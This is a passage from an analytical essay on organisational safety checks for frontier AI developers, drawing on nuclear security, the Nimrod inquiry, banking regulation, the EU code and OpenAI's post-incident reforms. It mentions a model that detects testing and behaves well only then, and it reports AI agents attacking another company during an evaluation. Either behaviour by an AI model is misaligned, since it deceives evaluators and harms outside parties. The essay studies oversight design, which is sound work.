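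Companies that call for regulation while continuing to race don't fit the test well either. They meet the first part because they can delay their own models. But by September 2026, few executives can have expected Washington to impose a limit soon. A company that carries on while believing that no limit is coming has accepted the risk or decided that stopping alone would achieve too little. Better examples would be a company's private plan that left out a safeguard because regulators would soon require it of everyone, or an official's memo that dropped a proposed test because a company had promised to run it.

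## Redundant checks: when another layer helps and when it does not

If any one layer may do less than it should, an obvious precaution is to add another that can catch the same problem, which engineers call redundancy. Several mediocre checks can together make a very reliable system, but only if they fail for different reasons and the people doing them keep trying.

### How much an extra check adds

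Suppose a safety team, an outside evaluator and a deployer each miss one dangerous fault in ten. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't affect the chance of a miss by another, the probability that a fault gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Small changes to these assumptions change that probability a great deal.

| Arrangement | Faults missed per 1,000 |
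|---|---|
| One check that misses 10% | 100 |
| Three independent checks that each miss 10% | 1 |
| Three independent checks that each miss 30% | 27 |
| Three checks that each miss 10%, including a 5% blind spot they all share | 50 |
| Two independent checks that each miss 32% | 102 |

Three lax checkers let through 27 times as many faults as three careful ones, but still fewer than one careful checker. A shared blind spot is worse than laxness. If 5% of 1,000 faults are of a kind that no checker can see, at least 50 will get through however many similar checks are added. A second check reduces the number getting through from 100 to about 53, and a third removes only another three.

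Suppose a careful checker working alone misses 10% of faults. If two checkers' misses are independent, the pair does worse than that when each misses more than about 32%, because 32% of 32% is slightly more than 10%. This is plausible. In Cymek's 2018 monitoring experiment, people with a partner found 25% fewer failures when only the team's result counted. The same drop would take the careful checker from catching 90% of faults to 67.5%, and two such checkers would together miss 10.6%. But if a lone checker catches only half the faults, two with the same drop would together catch 61%, so a second checker helps most where the first is weak.

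False alarms also add up. If each of three layers can stop a release and each independently objects to 10% of safe models, together they will block 27% of safe models. People who hear too many false alarms may stop responding to them. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, and set off several detectors. Bunn and Sagan recount in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that nobody checked the alarms until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to check the alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work. The site's many barriers and sensors all depended on guards who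 had grown tired of responding.

### Sagan's three warnings

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

Redundant checks can all fail at once for one shared reason, which is called common-cause failure. An added layer can itself be that reason. A new guard might be working for the attackers, and Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where an emergency safety device broke off inside the reactor in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant. *Unsafe at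 any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recalls a more recent case, in which a faulty update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, shows how adding backups can increase danger, using the example of an aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With one engine, 10% of flights end in disaster. A second engine cuts this to 2.8%, but a third raises it to 3.0% and a fourth to 3.9%, because each added engine could also explode. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it gives outside evaluators copies of an unreleased model. Each evaluator may find a fault that the others missed, but each copy also gives thieves another chance to steal the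 model.

Sagan's second reason is "social shirking", in which people work less reliably because they believe others will make up for it. Engineers can ignore this when their backup parts are machines, such as spare pumps, but guards know about each other and so may shirk.

The clearest example in Bunn and Sagan's guide involves the FBI. Its counterterrorism task force in San Diego found emails between Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, and a foreign terrorist. The Washington task force had jurisdiction over the case and gave it a lower priority than San Diego wanted. Each office thought the other was monitoring Hasan's later messages, but neither was. One phone call might have corrected the mistake. In November 2009, Hasan shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. The case comes very close to meeting the three-part test, but the cause of the mistaken belief leaves some doubt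 because Bunn and Sagan blame misunderstandings and poor information systems.

The third reason is that people who feel protected take bigger risks. Sagan uses this to explain the loss of *Challenger*. The joint that failed had two rubber seals, one a backup for the other, and the cold had stiffened both. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the manufacturer, Thiokol, wanted to postpone it because of the cold. In passages that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan describes how all four changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal.

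Sagan offers this as an alternative to production pressure and the normalization of deviance, but the explanations are compatible. Pressure to launch could have made the managers want a reason to agree, and the second seal gave them one. This isn't strictly structural complacency, because they were relying on a rubber seal rather than on another safety layer. A board that approves a riskier release because an outside evaluator will test the model first would be reasoning in the same way, but relying on people.

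### The case for more guards

In a reply published with Sagan's article, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect each other's performance but objected that nobody knew by how much. Sagan's illustration of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective and assumes that every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of each. Bunn tried milder assumptions, in which each newcomer reduces everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion. His formula gives these chances that at least one guard does the job:

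| Guards | Each newcomer subtracts 15 points | Each newcomer cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each newcomer cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards are useless. Bunn finds this implausible because experienced people around the world protect sites with large forces. But his percentages are also assumptions, and all three columns treat the guards' failures as independent.

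A larger guard force can also apply a two-person rule, so that nobody is ever alone with something dangerous, and one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five. Guards at some nuclear plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so reinforcements might make each of them more effective. But Bunn warns that hurried expansion can mean longer shifts, weaker background checks and less training. The same could happen if a law suddenly required every frontier developer to hire an outside evaluator.

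In *Redundancy in Designs*, the engineer Yellman (2006) also thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. In *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) worked out how much redundancy is worth having at different rates of common-cause failure. They concluded that blanket criticism of redundancy is misguided, and that engineers would do better to find and reduce the shared causes of failure.

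*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a site that hires more guards whenever people feel unsafe. Security rose and then fell, because the number of possible infiltrators grew while the site's ability to supervise guards stayed fixed. Shirking alone wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overconfidence alone didn't make security fall, but it left the site more exposed to infiltration. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that adding checkers without adding supervision is a mistake.

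Sagan saw value in backups. In a later guide, he and Bunn tell nuclear managers never to depend on a single protective measure, and say that genuine defence in depth can make theft very difficult.

### What makes two checks independent

NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers. That may have contributed, but it can't easily explain the whole failure. If 100 independent reviewers each had only a 5% chance of noticing the switches, there was a 99.4% chance that at least one would. The reviewers more likely shared a blind spot. For instance, they may all have worked from the same drawings, or nobody may have been assigned to check the switches.

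Separate information is one protection against this. The Ariane 5 rocket had a backup guidance computer that ran the same software as the main one, and in 1996 a number too large for that software shut down both. Downer contrasts this duplication with how US Navy navigators fix a ship's position, using both satellites and bearings from known landmarks. An outside evaluator who starts from the developer's test results is more like the backup computer, while one who studies records of what people actually do with the model is more like a navigator checking landmarks. Separate information shouldn't mean less information, though, because even an independent evaluator is useless if they see almost nothing.

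Safety checks that use the same method can fail together. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves well because of it, it may deceive the staff, the safety team and the outside evaluator, even if they all work honestly. Hiring a fourth team to run similar tests would add little. Examining the model's internal workings, or monitoring it in ordinary use, might catch what the tests miss.

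Even separate teams tend to produce similar designs when their engineers come from similar professional cultures and receive the same specification. According to Downer, experiments suggest that deliberately varied designs are safer than identical ones but less safe than fully independent ones would be.

Funding can give several checkers the same reason to be lenient, as it did for the credit-rating agencies before 2008. Evaluators who charge nothing can also share a reason to be lenient if they depend on one developer for access.

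A team can also have its own budget and methods and still answer to the people it is supposed to check. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department tested how the bank would cope with higher interest rates. The test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable, and the department responded by changing a core assumption in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, its customers rushed to withdraw their money and it collapsed. The second check had found the problem, but the bank's culture didn't welcome the finding. Kroll and colleagues argue that an internal critic needs relevant information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Telling someone to play devil's advocate has had limited effects in experiments, especially when everyone knows that the dissent is part of the procedure.

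Evaluators' careers are the hardest thing to separate from developers. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year may not want to embarrass it, and people who trained at the same few companies may share assumptions about which dangers are realistic. But barring anyone who has worked at a developer from being an evaluator would exclude many of those who understand the models best. Movement between employers can also help safety, because experts in demand can leave a company they think isn't serious about it.

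A company can measure how often two checkers miss the same faults. If each misses 10% of all faults and both miss the same 1%, their misses look independent. If both miss the same 6%, most of the benefit of the second checker is lost. This method works for fairly common faults. For very rare ones, as Downer points out about aircraft, nobody can run enough tests to find out how often two systems fail together.

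### Three lines of defence

Banks have a standard way of separating these roles, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts to AI companies. The first line is the people who run a business activity and manage its risks. The second line is risk specialists who advise and monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who report to the board on whether the other two are working.

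At an AI developer, the first line would run from the researchers in charge of individual projects to executives such as the chief technology officer. A safety team with the standing to challenge them would belong to the second line. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the large technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted the model, although the large companies seemed to have internal auditors.

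The three lines do different jobs, so it would be wrong to multiply their miss rates as if they were independent checks. The second line mostly examines how the first manages risk, using information that the first supplies, and may not realise that it sees only what the first chooses to show it. If a researcher never mentions an odd test result, the specialists and the auditors may both miss it.

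Most large organisations say they use the model. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. A 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland found that adoption was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defense together reduce risk. There is some support for internal audit. In one survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited. But the sample was small, and passing an audit may make managers feel safer even if the risk has not fallen.

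The best-known criticism of the model comes from banking. In 2013, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards said that it had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security", blurred responsibility and diluted accountability, according to Reputability (2013), a consultancy's blog. The Commission also found that outside auditors had failed as the last line of defence and had at worst been "cheerleaders" for questionable reporting (Accountancy Age, *Auditors acted as “cheerleaders” for questionable bank reporting*, 2013).

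This is a serious criticism of banks that had several layers of checking, but it doesn't show that fewer layers would have done better. Schuett notes that banks may have applied the model badly, and that it became far more popular after the crisis, when regulators began recommending it. People in the first line earned more by taking risks, and the specialists in the second were often too close to them or knew too little to challenge them, but these known weaknesses would be a problem under any arrangement.

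A decade later, the complaints were similar. FMSB's *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), a guide for financial firms, says the model has contributed to siloed knowledge, disputed accountabilities and excessive duplication. This suggests that firms can duplicate some work while responsibility for other work remains in dispute.

### When one pressure weakens every layer

People often picture layered safety as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Kroll and colleagues object that this treats failure as random, when risk depends on how an organisation works. For example, a rush to release a model can shorten the safety team's testing, the outside evaluator's access and the board's time to read the results.

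Average miss rates can greatly overstate the protection that several layers provide. Suppose three layers each miss 5% of faults when they have enough time and 50% when they are rushed, and that one release in ten is rushed. Over all releases, each layer misses 9.5%. Multiplying these averages gives a chance of about 1 in 1,200 that a fault will get past all three. The actual chance is about 1 in 80, and 99% of those failures will come from rushed releases. Adding a fourth layer subject to the same deadline would help much less than giving the existing three more time.

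Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended. At Chernobyl, the operators insisted that they had followed procedure, and investigators found no specific component failure. Checking each part separately won't reveal a danger that arises from how the parts interact. Kroll and colleagues would put checks where they matter most and, where possible, redesign the system to eliminate the hazard.

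The objection is a little unfair to James Reason, the psychologist who devised the Swiss cheese picture. Downer cites Reason's argument that most significant human errors are "latent", hidden in an organisation until something exposes them, which is hardly a random process. Kroll and colleagues recommend partly overlapping responsibilities, provided that somebody watches for the coordination problems these create. Their evidence comes from notable disasters, so it can't show how often a second layer prevented one. But they do refute the idea that you can tell how safe a system is by counting its layers.

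### What another committee costs

Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consultancy's white paper that recommends at least seven oversight bodies for AI, including a governance committee, an ethics board and a reputation response team. The essay argues that the bodies will delay decisions, that nobody will be accountable for the result, and that the arrangement may come to provide only the appearance of oversight.

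If a project needs approval from seven bodies in turn and each meets once a month, it will spend an average of three and a half months waiting for meetings. If each meets quarterly, the wait is ten and a half months. If each body also has a 10% chance of rejecting a sound project, only 48% of sound projects will get through all seven.

The complaint about accountability describes structural complacency. The essay expects committee members to assume that others have reviewed a project rigorously, so every committee approves it superficially. This seems to conflict with the prediction that any one committee might veto the project, but both problems can occur together. Most of the delay comes from scheduling, so a company could wait months for seven approvals and get no serious review from any committee.

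The essay doesn't study any company's committees, and it concedes that hospitals and financial firms may be right to build in some friction. A frontier developer could make the same case, since a month's delay does little harm compared with releasing a catastrophically dangerous model. The better test of a committee is whether it can find something the others can't. A body that reads the same summary as the one before it mainly adds waiting time, and a reputation response team isn't a check on safety.

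### Keeping checkers alert

Brooker (2019), an engineer who works on replicated computer systems, says redundancy helps only if the system can reliably detect which of its components are working. Organisations rarely know which of their checkers are working, because a team that finds no problems may have missed them or may have had none to find. Several designs can help, though the evidence for them varies.

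Blind second checks, done independently of the first, have the best experimental support. They worked well in Cymek's inspection experiments, but nurses hardly ever did them in practice. For an AI model, an outside evaluator could record its own conclusions before reading the developer's. This takes longer than reviewing the developer's report, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

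Planted faults test whether people are checking for problems. Bunn and Sagan report that a manufacturer of radiation detectors gave a security expert a radioactive sample, confident that its machine would catch it, and the expert carried it through undetected three times out of five. American nuclear plants also face mock attacks, which the regulator increased from about once every eight years to once every three after 2001, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*. Bunn considers such tests enormously valuable for finding weaknesses. The tests don't show whether guards stay more alert between them, but frequent planted faults should at least stop people from getting used to finding nothing.

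A developer could do something similar by slipping a model deliberately trained to misbehave into the safety team's normal work. The team would have to catch all of 29 planted faults before the developer could be 95% confident that the team misses fewer than one in ten. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

Checkers can also cheat when they are tested. For years, the contractor that guarded Y-12 told its officers up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. Several participants said the defenders disabled the sensors that recorded when they were shot. The contractor earned "outstanding" ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses. The people who plant the faults therefore need to be independent of the people being tested and keep the details secret from them.

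Publishing each layer's miss rate would let boards and regulators see which checks deserve their trust. There is no direct evidence on how this affects safety teams; the closest is the laboratory finding that individual feedback keeps partners checking. One model for acting on these rates is the "error budget", a limit some technology companies set on how much failure they will accept from an online service. A service that may be down 0.1% of the time is allowed about 43 minutes of downtime a month. Once it has used those, engineers can delay new features. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders commit to the limit in advance and deliberately make it hard to override.

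However, an outside evaluator who is told that the safety team misses only 1% of faults might put in less effort, just as second checkers in the laboratory relaxed when they saw that the first was nearly faultless. It may be wiser to give the figures to the board and the team concerned, but withhold them from anyone who has to repeat the check.

Regularly rotating who checks what should stop one person's mistake or habit from affecting every check. The nearest evidence comes from aircraft maintenance. All three engines on one Lockheed airliner failed together because the same staff had serviced them and left the same seals out of each. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. That rule doesn't require rotation, and Downer cites no test of whether it makes mechanics more careful.

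Moving people around can also hide a problem. Nidal Hasan's superiors at Walter Reed, the army hospital where he worked before Fort Hood, knew that he would soon be someone else's responsibility. The army kept detailed personal files only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved on, so his new commanders received positive evaluations that omitted the warning signs. A company that rotates its safety reviewers would need to keep their unresolved concerns in the model's records.

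## Explicit ownership: naming who decides and who can stop

Extra checks don't help if nobody has to act on what they find. The other main remedy for structural complacency is to give each safety decision an owner, a named person who must make it and answer for it. British military aviation did this after losing an aircraft that three organisations had helped to assess.

### The Nimrod safety case

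On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave for the UK government, traced the danger to design flaws dating back to about 1969.

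The best chance to find those flaws came between 2001 and 2005, when the Nimrod got its first safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the aircraft's maker, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ each failed differently, according to the review's executive summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer. The project team put a fairly junior person in charge, didn't read BAE's reports carefully and signed off the work.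 It later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the handover happened "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon", and that very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed.

The project team comes close to meeting the three-part test. It could have read the reports, and in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave describes an assumption that handing the safety case to the manufacturer meant "you could relax". But the people involved also thought the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that belief doesn't depend on any other layer. The ministry was also trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a veterans'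 association's copy of part of the review, describes how safety "slipped off the top of the agenda". BAE's conduct was concealment rather than complacency. QinetiQ never clarified its role, so it may not have known how much it was supposed to check.

Haddon-Cave also blamed a "dilution" of responsibility. The ministry had so many safety committees and working parties that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. In a statement about the *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations and to set up "an entirely new Duty Holder structure".

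### What an owner needs

A duty holder is an officer who is personally and legally accountable for the risk to life from a group of aircraft. Under *RA 1020*, the Ministry of Defence's regulation on the role, the head of each service is a duty holder and appoints others by name at two lower levels. The military aviation regulator must endorse those appointments, and the appointees must formally accept the responsibility.

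The regulation and the Nimrod's history suggest six requirements for owning a safety decision:

1. A named person. Three organisations signed off the Nimrod's safety case, but none of them had clearly taken charge of the whole. When a safety case passes from one duty holder to another, the ministry requires a review, so the new owner doesn't simply inherit a signature.
2. Authority to stop. Duty holders should halt routine flying if they can't show that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The ordinary chain of command may not try to influence that judgment.
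3. The information and budget to judge. The regulation says that duty holders responsible for operating aircraft should have "access to all the levers" for managing risk. They also get engineering advisers and a chance to ask for money during budget planning.
4. A deadline. A commander with an urgent operational need can take an aircraft beyond the duty holder's limits. The ministry normally considers 72 hours the longest reasonable time before somebody either extends the limits or ends the activity.
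5. A default if nobody answers. Nimrods kept flying while 40% of the hazards on file were still open. If an open hazard had grounded the fleet after a fixed period, somebody would have had to deal with it.
6. A record. Duty holders record their objections formally. If the ministry overrules one in its annual budget, a named senior officer must own that decision, and the duty holder still doesn't have to accept the risk.

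It is hard to tell how much safer duty holders have made military flying, because accidents like the Nimrod's are rare and the ministry also changed its regulator, safety cases and accident inquiries when it introduced them. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* tracked whether the ministry had carried out the reforms by 2012, which is easier to establish than whether they prevented accidents.

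### Senior managers in British banks

Banking has a longer record of what happens to owners when something goes wrong. The Parliamentary Commission that criticised the three lines of defence in 2013 also complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Its proposals led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applied to banks from March 2016 and later to insurers and other financial firms.

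Under the regime, each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business that person answers for. The firm also keeps a map of how these statements fit together, so that gaps and overlaps should be visible before anything fails. Under a legal "duty of responsibility", a regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for that activity, and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regulator has to prove that the manager didn't take those steps. Parliament had originally planned to make managers prove that they had, but it dropped this before the regime began.

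The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how a statement of responsibilities can keep an owner from passing on the blame. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by another company, SABIS, and millions of them had problems using their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' soundness, found that TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised SABIS properly. Linklaters, a law firm, points out that the PRA started from Abarca's statement of responsibilities, which covered the migration, the relationship with SABIS and compliance with the outsourcing rules. Abarca could rely on SABIS to run the computers, but he was responsible for checking whether it was ready.

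His fine was £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling early, while TSB paid £48.65 million, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Such cases are rare. Figures from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main regulator, show that of 18 investigations involving senior managers from 2016 to 2020, one ended in a fine, one in a ban and one in a formal undertaking. The other 15 ended without formal action, although the FCA sometimes dealt with the problem through ordinary supervision. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) found that the FCA had closed 32 senior-manager cases since the start of 2022 and taken action in only two.

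Even these figures may overstate how often regulators punish poor oversight. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for his own attempt to identify a whistleblower rather than for a failure in an area he managed. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* describes a later PRA case as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, and the second about reasonable steps.

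There may be few penalties because managers are taking more care, knowing what they answer for, or because regulators find the cases too hard to prove. The number of penalties can't show which explanation is right. In an evaluation the PRA published in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious incentive to tell their regulator that.

The UK government is now loosening the rules. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets a target of halving the administrative burden. It would take the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities out of legislation and let regulators write their own. It would also remove the legal duty of annual certification for less senior staff who could do serious harm. Several firms said the certificate had become a formality. A few respondents warned that cutting the number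 of senior roles too far could leave gaps in accountability or overload the remaining managers. Most respondents were firms or their trade bodies, so their support for lighter rules isn't surprising. The complaint about certificates is still plausible, because it resembles what happened to the Nimrod's paperwork.

The regulators made a first round of smaller changes in April 2026, in the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) and the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). The larger changes need a new law. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that the bill was in the House of Lords and might pass by the end of the year. The same bulletin summarises the Mills Review of AI in consumer finance, which found that automation strains the regime. When an AI system acts within set limits and people only monitor it, everyone may still know which manager is accountable, but that manager will find it harder to exercise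 control or to prove that they took reasonable steps.

### What the EU code asks of AI developers

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. For the most capable models, the code's safety chapter asks signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that such models could create:

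| Responsibility | Who can hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversee how the company handles the risks | A board committee or another independent body |
| Own and manage the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or product development |
| Support and monitor that work | An executive who does not run those activities |
| Give assurance that the work is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit |

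Signatories must also give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. This addresses one of the weaknesses that made the Nimrod safety case fail, where a junior person had the task without the means to do it.

The British ministry deliberately runs its duty holders alongside the chain of command to create some tension between safety and delivery. The code instead makes the executives who develop and sell the models own the risk. They understand the risk best and can change the product, but they are also under the most pressure to release it. The monitoring executive must be separate from them, but the code doesn't require that this person be able to stop a release. It also sets no general deadline for answering a warning and doesn't require work to stop if nobody answers.

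Companies send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps manage the risks. Outsiders may therefore never learn who holds each responsibility. Signatories have committed to the code, and the Commission can enforce the AI Act duties that underlie it, but neither fact shows that a particular person at a company could stop a model immediately.

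### OpenAI's rules for stopping a test

OpenAI came closer to answering that question after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its technical report lists reforms under the heading "Changes made", but their wording shows that several were still plans.

| Change | Status when OpenAI reported it |
|---|---|
| Monitors read models' reasoning and page staff, day or night, about the most severe alerts | Running, but not yet on every workload |
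| Staff who answer a page can end the experiment | In place |
| Teams pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | In place as an expectation |
| The system shuts down an evaluation if nobody answers | In development |
| Responders can halt every evaluation of a given type at once | In development |
| Written triggers tell staff which behaviour they must escalate | In development |
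| Decision rights settle who may pause work, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart | Promised |

OpenAI's own account is the only evidence that any of this is running. If it works as described, the 30-minute rule is an improvement because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the on-call staff could let the evaluation continue because nothing seemed to require stopping it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show conclusively that the alert was false, which the agents' message board would have made difficult. The rule may not have covered that alert, though, because the alert came from a network security tool and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning.

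Pausing when in doubt makes sense even if most alerts turn out to be harmless. Suppose a pause wastes $100,000 of staff and computer time, and an attack on another company would cost $50 million. A pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.2%.

The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't name anyone. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity, so each team could wait for another to do it. If a team loses a fifth as much by pausing as it gains from preventing harm, the volunteer's dilemma formula gives a 9% chance that none of the three acts. Automatic shutdown would remove this risk when nobody answers the page, but not when all three teams answer and none decides. Decision rights would close that gap, and they are also what OpenAI lacked most when it restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Until OpenAI says who approves a restart,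 a pause could end the same way.

### Mapping one release decision

A company can look for such gaps before anything goes wrong. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, propose a method built on the sentence "Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)." An actor is a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The sentence can describe the actor's role, which matters most before an accident, or what the actor caused, is legally liable for or deserves moral blame for.

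The analysts first list the actors, the tasks, and the documents or other resources that pass between them, and draw the links. Then they check each task against guidewords such as "missing", "partial", "late", "overloaded", "duplicated" and "misassigned". Engineers have long used similar prompts to find faults in chemical plants.

Imagine a developer that plans to release a model on a Friday. The model can work on its own for days at a time. A first draft of the responsibilities might look like this:

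| Actor | Is responsible for | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of evaluations | Reporting what the model can do | Partial: the tests last an hour, but customers will run the model for days | Run longer tests or limit the product |
| Outside evaluator | Testing for help with biological weapons | Duplicated: the internal team runs the same test | Run a different test |
| Head of security | Confirming that the safeguards work | Overloaded: three releases fall in the same week | Appoint a deputy or move a release |
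| Head of product | Deciding whether to release | Misassigned: the head of product's bonus depends on the launch date | Give the decision to the chief risk officer |
| Board committee | Reviewing any serious risk the company accepts | Late: it meets the following week | Meet on Wednesday or delay the release |
| Nobody | Withdrawing the model if it causes harm | Missing | Name an on-call manager who can withdraw it |

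With those corrections, the central entry would read: "The chief risk officer is responsible for deciding, by noon on Thursday, whether to release the model." The reports are due on Tuesday, and the chief risk officer has a budget for further tests. If a report is missing or the chief risk officer has not decided by noon, the release does not go ahead. The chief executive can overrule a refusal only in writing, with reasons and a copy to the board committee. The same page authorizes the on-call manager to withdraw the model at any hour without first asking the chief risk officer.

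This takes an afternoon, and most of the value comes from the disagreements it brings up. The evidence for the method is thin. Ryan and colleagues tried it on a fatal car accident whose causes investigators had already established, and on a medical prediction system they were developing themselves. They haven't compared teams that use it with teams that don't. They also accept that nobody can map every decision that affects safety, so a company would have to choose the few that matter most.

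### When the owner becomes a scapegoat

The car accident that Ryan and colleagues studied is also the best argument against naming an owner. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software kept changing how it classified her, and lost track of her path each time. Uber had switched off the car's automatic braking, had done too little risk analysis and wasn't checking whether its safety drivers paid attention. Prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable, but the safety driver, who had been distracted, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

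The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the company behind it. Ryan and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink". An AI company could easily create one on purpose by naming a mid-level safety manager as the owner of every release.

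The safety driver, though, met few of the requirements for an owner. She could take the wheel but had no say over the brakes, the software or the length of her shifts, and the system's warning came too late to help her. The case is a good reason not to hold people responsible for risks they can't control, but a weaker reason to leave those risks without an owner, because Uber's managers could have changed all of these things and no public document named any of them as responsible. If one had, investigators would have had someone else to question.

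Haddon-Cave's review suggests that blame can reach senior people if an inquiry traces decisions instead of stopping at the last person to touch the equipment. He singled out ten people for significant criticism. Eight had managed or advised on the safety case, and the other two had run the military logistics organisation during the years of cuts.

An owner who fears punishment for any bad outcome may refuse every release, hide doubtful results or leave the job to somebody less scrupulous. Haddon-Cave recommended a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes safely but answer for recklessness. Similarly, under the British banking rule, a manager who took reasonable steps isn't liable even if the bank fails.

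### Owners without power and colleagues who relax

A company can also name an owner without giving them the budget or powers to do the job. The duty-holder regulation is meant to prevent this, but it can't provide a budget, and a duty holder whose only effective power is to ground a whole fleet may hesitate to use it over a moderate risk. Smaller powers, such as ordering another test or limiting how long a model may run unattended, are useful because they cause less disruption, so an owner can use them often.

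The simplest test of an owner's authority is whether they have ever used it and kept their job. The chair of OpenAI's board committee testified to two formal requests for delay, so by that test the chair has some real power over releases. No public record yet shows that the staff who can now end an internal experiment have done so and kept their jobs.

A harder problem is that naming an owner may make everyone else feel free to stop looking, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts. If five teams each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a fault, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. If the company names one team as the owner and the other four stop looking, the chance falls to 30%. Even if the owner becomes twice as likely to notice the fault, the chance is only 60%.

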